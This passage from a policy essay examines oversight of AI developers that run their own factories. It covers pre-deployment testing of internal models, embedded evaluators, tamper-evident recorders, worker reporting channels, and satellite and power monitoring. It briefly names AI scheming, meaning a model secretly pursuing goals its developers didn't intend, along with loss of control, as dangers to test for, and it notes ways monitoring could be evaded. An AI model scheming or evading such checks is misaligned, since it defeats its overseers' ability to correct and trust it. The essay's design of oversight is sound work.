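Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models, and assigning auditors at random does little if there are only two to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent. It was discussing a proposal to require the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate each model before release.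 But CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would hardly constrain them.

### Would plans for AI laboratories reach the factory floor?

The most detailed proposals for checking internal models were written mainly with laboratories in mind. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test advanced models before using them internally, especially for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. A technical team would run the tests. A board, preferably of outside experts, would then decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what. The company would log this use, share its test results and rules with selected government agencies, and write emergency plans with them.

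These are recommendations to companies, and the restrictions would apply only if tests found certain dangers. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy, land or faster permits in return for information. A developer with its own power plant needs the energy less but may want the permits badly. Trading permits for information is dangerous, because an agency that has promised a quick air permit in exchange for test results will find it harder to protect the people who breathe the exhaust.

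Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to require outside checks on AI developers. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access much like an employee's, as some supervisors do in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would test the models, and the government could block internal use as well as public release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve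 AI, and slow the industry's overall progress.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small, custom models can't. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

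Sacks's point about fixed costs matters especially for factories. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be less than 0.03% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a robot maker with $20 million in annual sales. The small company might sell itself to a developer to escape the cost, so a rule meant to make integrated companies safer could create more of them. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply, that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when people can download and modify them. A company's motive for supporting a rule also doesn't tell us whether the rule is good, since companies can profit from good rules. Lawmakers could reserve the expensive tests for frontier models and match the rules for machines to the size of the hazard.

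Neither plan would cover much of what happens in a factory. Both would cover a frontier model that runs the robots, and Amodei's would let the government stop the company from using it. But Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out most small, specialised systems, and Amodei's plan tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An evaluator at headquarters could read every training log without noticing that someone had removed a safety guard at a factory in Texas. Lawmakers could partly fix this by giving evaluators access to every site where the model runs.

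Bank supervision also shows that access is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

Some developers already let outside reviewers see confidential material, even though developers worry about leaks. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. Evaluators with an employee's access could steal secrets as easily as staff can, so they need the same background checks and computer restrictions.

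Amodei's plan may not become law soon. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found that no new laws had followed. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passed.

### A factory that has to buy from its parent

A law could require the developer to put its factory in a separate subsidiary, which would recreate some of the records that integration removes. The subsidiary would license the model from its parent at arm's length under a written contract, file that contract with a regulator, keep its own accounts and record every fault.

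US banks must deal with their sister companies on market terms, and a bank's loans to any one of them, together with similar dealings, generally can't exceed 10% of its capital. Supervisors can compare the interest rate on a loan with what other banks charge. They would have much more trouble judging the terms on which an AI developer supplies its sister companies with a model that nobody else can buy.

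This design would mainly help outsiders monitor deployment, and would give courts documents if something went wrong. It wouldn't reveal much misuse, because the factory's manager would still report to the parent and have little reason to complain. US railroads showed long ago how easily a company can separate its businesses in name only. The separation would be more real if a safety officer could refuse model updates and the parent couldn't dismiss that officer without the regulator's approval. But this would also slow the joint engineering that was one reason for integrating.

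Separate companies can also make enforcement harder, as the NAACP found in Southaven. A law that required subsidiaries would therefore have to keep the parent company liable for their actions.

### A recorder the company can't rewrite

Aircraft carry flight recorders so investigators don't have to rely on the airline's account of a crash. A recorder in a robot plant could store the model version, sensor readings, commands to the machines, and the name of anyone who overrode a command.

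The recorder could make tampering evident by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each minute's data and the previous minute's hash. Changing one old entry would change its hash and every later one. If the recorder sent each hash to an outside custodian straight away, the company couldn't alter the log without creating a mismatch. The hashes from 1,000 robots would total only 46 megabytes a day, at 32 bytes per robot per minute, and nobody could reconstruct a trade secret from them.

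But hashes can only show that someone has altered the data. If the company erased the log, the custodian would have no data to give an investigator. The recorder should also send the custodian a full copy of the data from the most important periods, such as the ten minutes before every injury or emergency stop. It could encrypt the copy, with a court or regulator holding the key, so that a thief who broke into the custodian's computers couldn't read it.

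Recorders mostly help outsiders investigate accidents and prove violations. They could also reveal misuse if they logged who gave the model its instructions and an outsider read the logs. Storage is cheap, but cameras would also record workers all day, so the law would have to bar managers from using the footage to discipline them.

Trucks in the EU carry sealed recorders, called tachographs, which log driving and rest times so that police can check them at the roadside. Some drivers have used magnets to interfere with the sensor, so that a working recorder logged a moving truck as parked. Sensors in a robot factory could be tampered with in the same way, so inspectors would need to test some of them without warning, as the colleges in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings.

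### Workers who can report safely

A technician may notice that a robot moves strangely after an update, or that a manager is asking the model about union members, long before an inspector does. Stix and colleagues recommend an anonymous reporting system run by an independent third party, with penalties for companies that retaliate. They also recommend protecting outside evaluators who report problems. In a factory, protection should cover technicians, cleaners and contractors, not just the safety staff whom SB 53 mainly protects.

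In US aviation, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A person who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. People may be more willing to report to an agency that can't punish them, but another agency then has to act on what they say.

Whistleblowing is probably the best way to detect misuse, since most misuse can't be seen from outside. It is also cheap, but it only works if there are people on site to notice the misuse. At a plant with only 12 technicians, anonymity would help little because the company could easily guess who had reported it. The technicians would need legal protection and perhaps money. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines in large cases, which can make up for a lost career.

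### What satellites and power meters can add

Outsiders can monitor data centres by satellite without the company's cooperation or a new law. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units on and around a building indicate how much power it can use. Epoch AI uses that power figure to estimate how much computing capacity the site could hold. Repeated images show how fast the company is building.

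Satellite images reveal less about a robot factory than about a large power plant, because a company can hide equipment under a roof more easily than it can hide the plant's heat. Images of a factory's roof may show that the building is large and well ventilated, but not how many robots it contains. They could still reveal an unlicensed extension or a new generator.

A law could also require sealed meters on the company's generators and data halls, with readings sent directly to the regulator. These would replace some of the information lost when a company stops buying electricity from a utility. They might also give a clue about what the computers are doing, since training a large model can make thousands of chips start and pause together, causing sharp swings in power use. But batteries can smooth out those swings, and a developer that builds its own power system may well install some.

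Electricity meters are cheap and reveal few trade secrets, although detailed readings could help an attacker find weak points in the power supply. They would mainly help regulators monitor how large a deployment could be and enforce limits on a site's size. Regulators couldn't use the readings to distinguish an ordinary night shift from one that is making weapons.

### Combining the designs in one robot plant

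Suppose a developer builds a plant where a frontier model directs 1,000 robots making delivery drones, and also owns the data centre and the generators. The table shows which designs would close each gap in oversight, and how the developer could still get around them.

| Gap | Designs that would close most of it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders don't know which model runs the line | Duty to register use, recorder, resident inspectors | An unregistered model runs on equipment without a recorder |
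| A robot injures someone and the log disappears | Recorder with an outside copy | Faulty or disconnected sensors |
| A manager uses the model to identify union organisers | Log of instructions, worker channel | The manager uses another model on an office computer |
| The plant starts making attack drones | Licence that lists its products, resident inspectors, worker channel | The government ordered the drones and keeps them secret |
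| The site expands without permission | Satellites, power meters, licence | The company puts new equipment in an existing building |
| The company ignores an order | Licence the regulator can suspend | The government needs what the plant makes |

These forms of oversight work much better together. A recorder is of little use unless someone may read its log. Inspectors need that log to check the company's account of past events, and a worker's tip can help them find the right hour. If lawmakers would accept only part of the package, a duty to register use, a recorder with a copy of its log kept outside the company, and a protected channel for workers to report problems would probably achieve the most for the money. These measures wouldn't let regulators close a plant, which would require a licensing system.

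The subsidiary doesn't appear in the table because it would add little to a plant that already had a recorder and inspectors. It makes more sense where a legislature refuses to create a new inspectorate, since courts and accountants already know how to examine dealings between related companies.

Resident inspectors are worth their cost only at large or dangerous plants. If two of them cost $600,000 a year, that would be less than 0.004% of the $16.8 billion planned for Terafab's first phase. For a workshop with five fenced robots, occasional audits paid for from a central fund would be enough.

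Governments can try some of this without waiting for a national AI law. Texas offered SpaceX a grant for Terafab before the plant existed, and could have asked for a recorder and an inspector's office in return.
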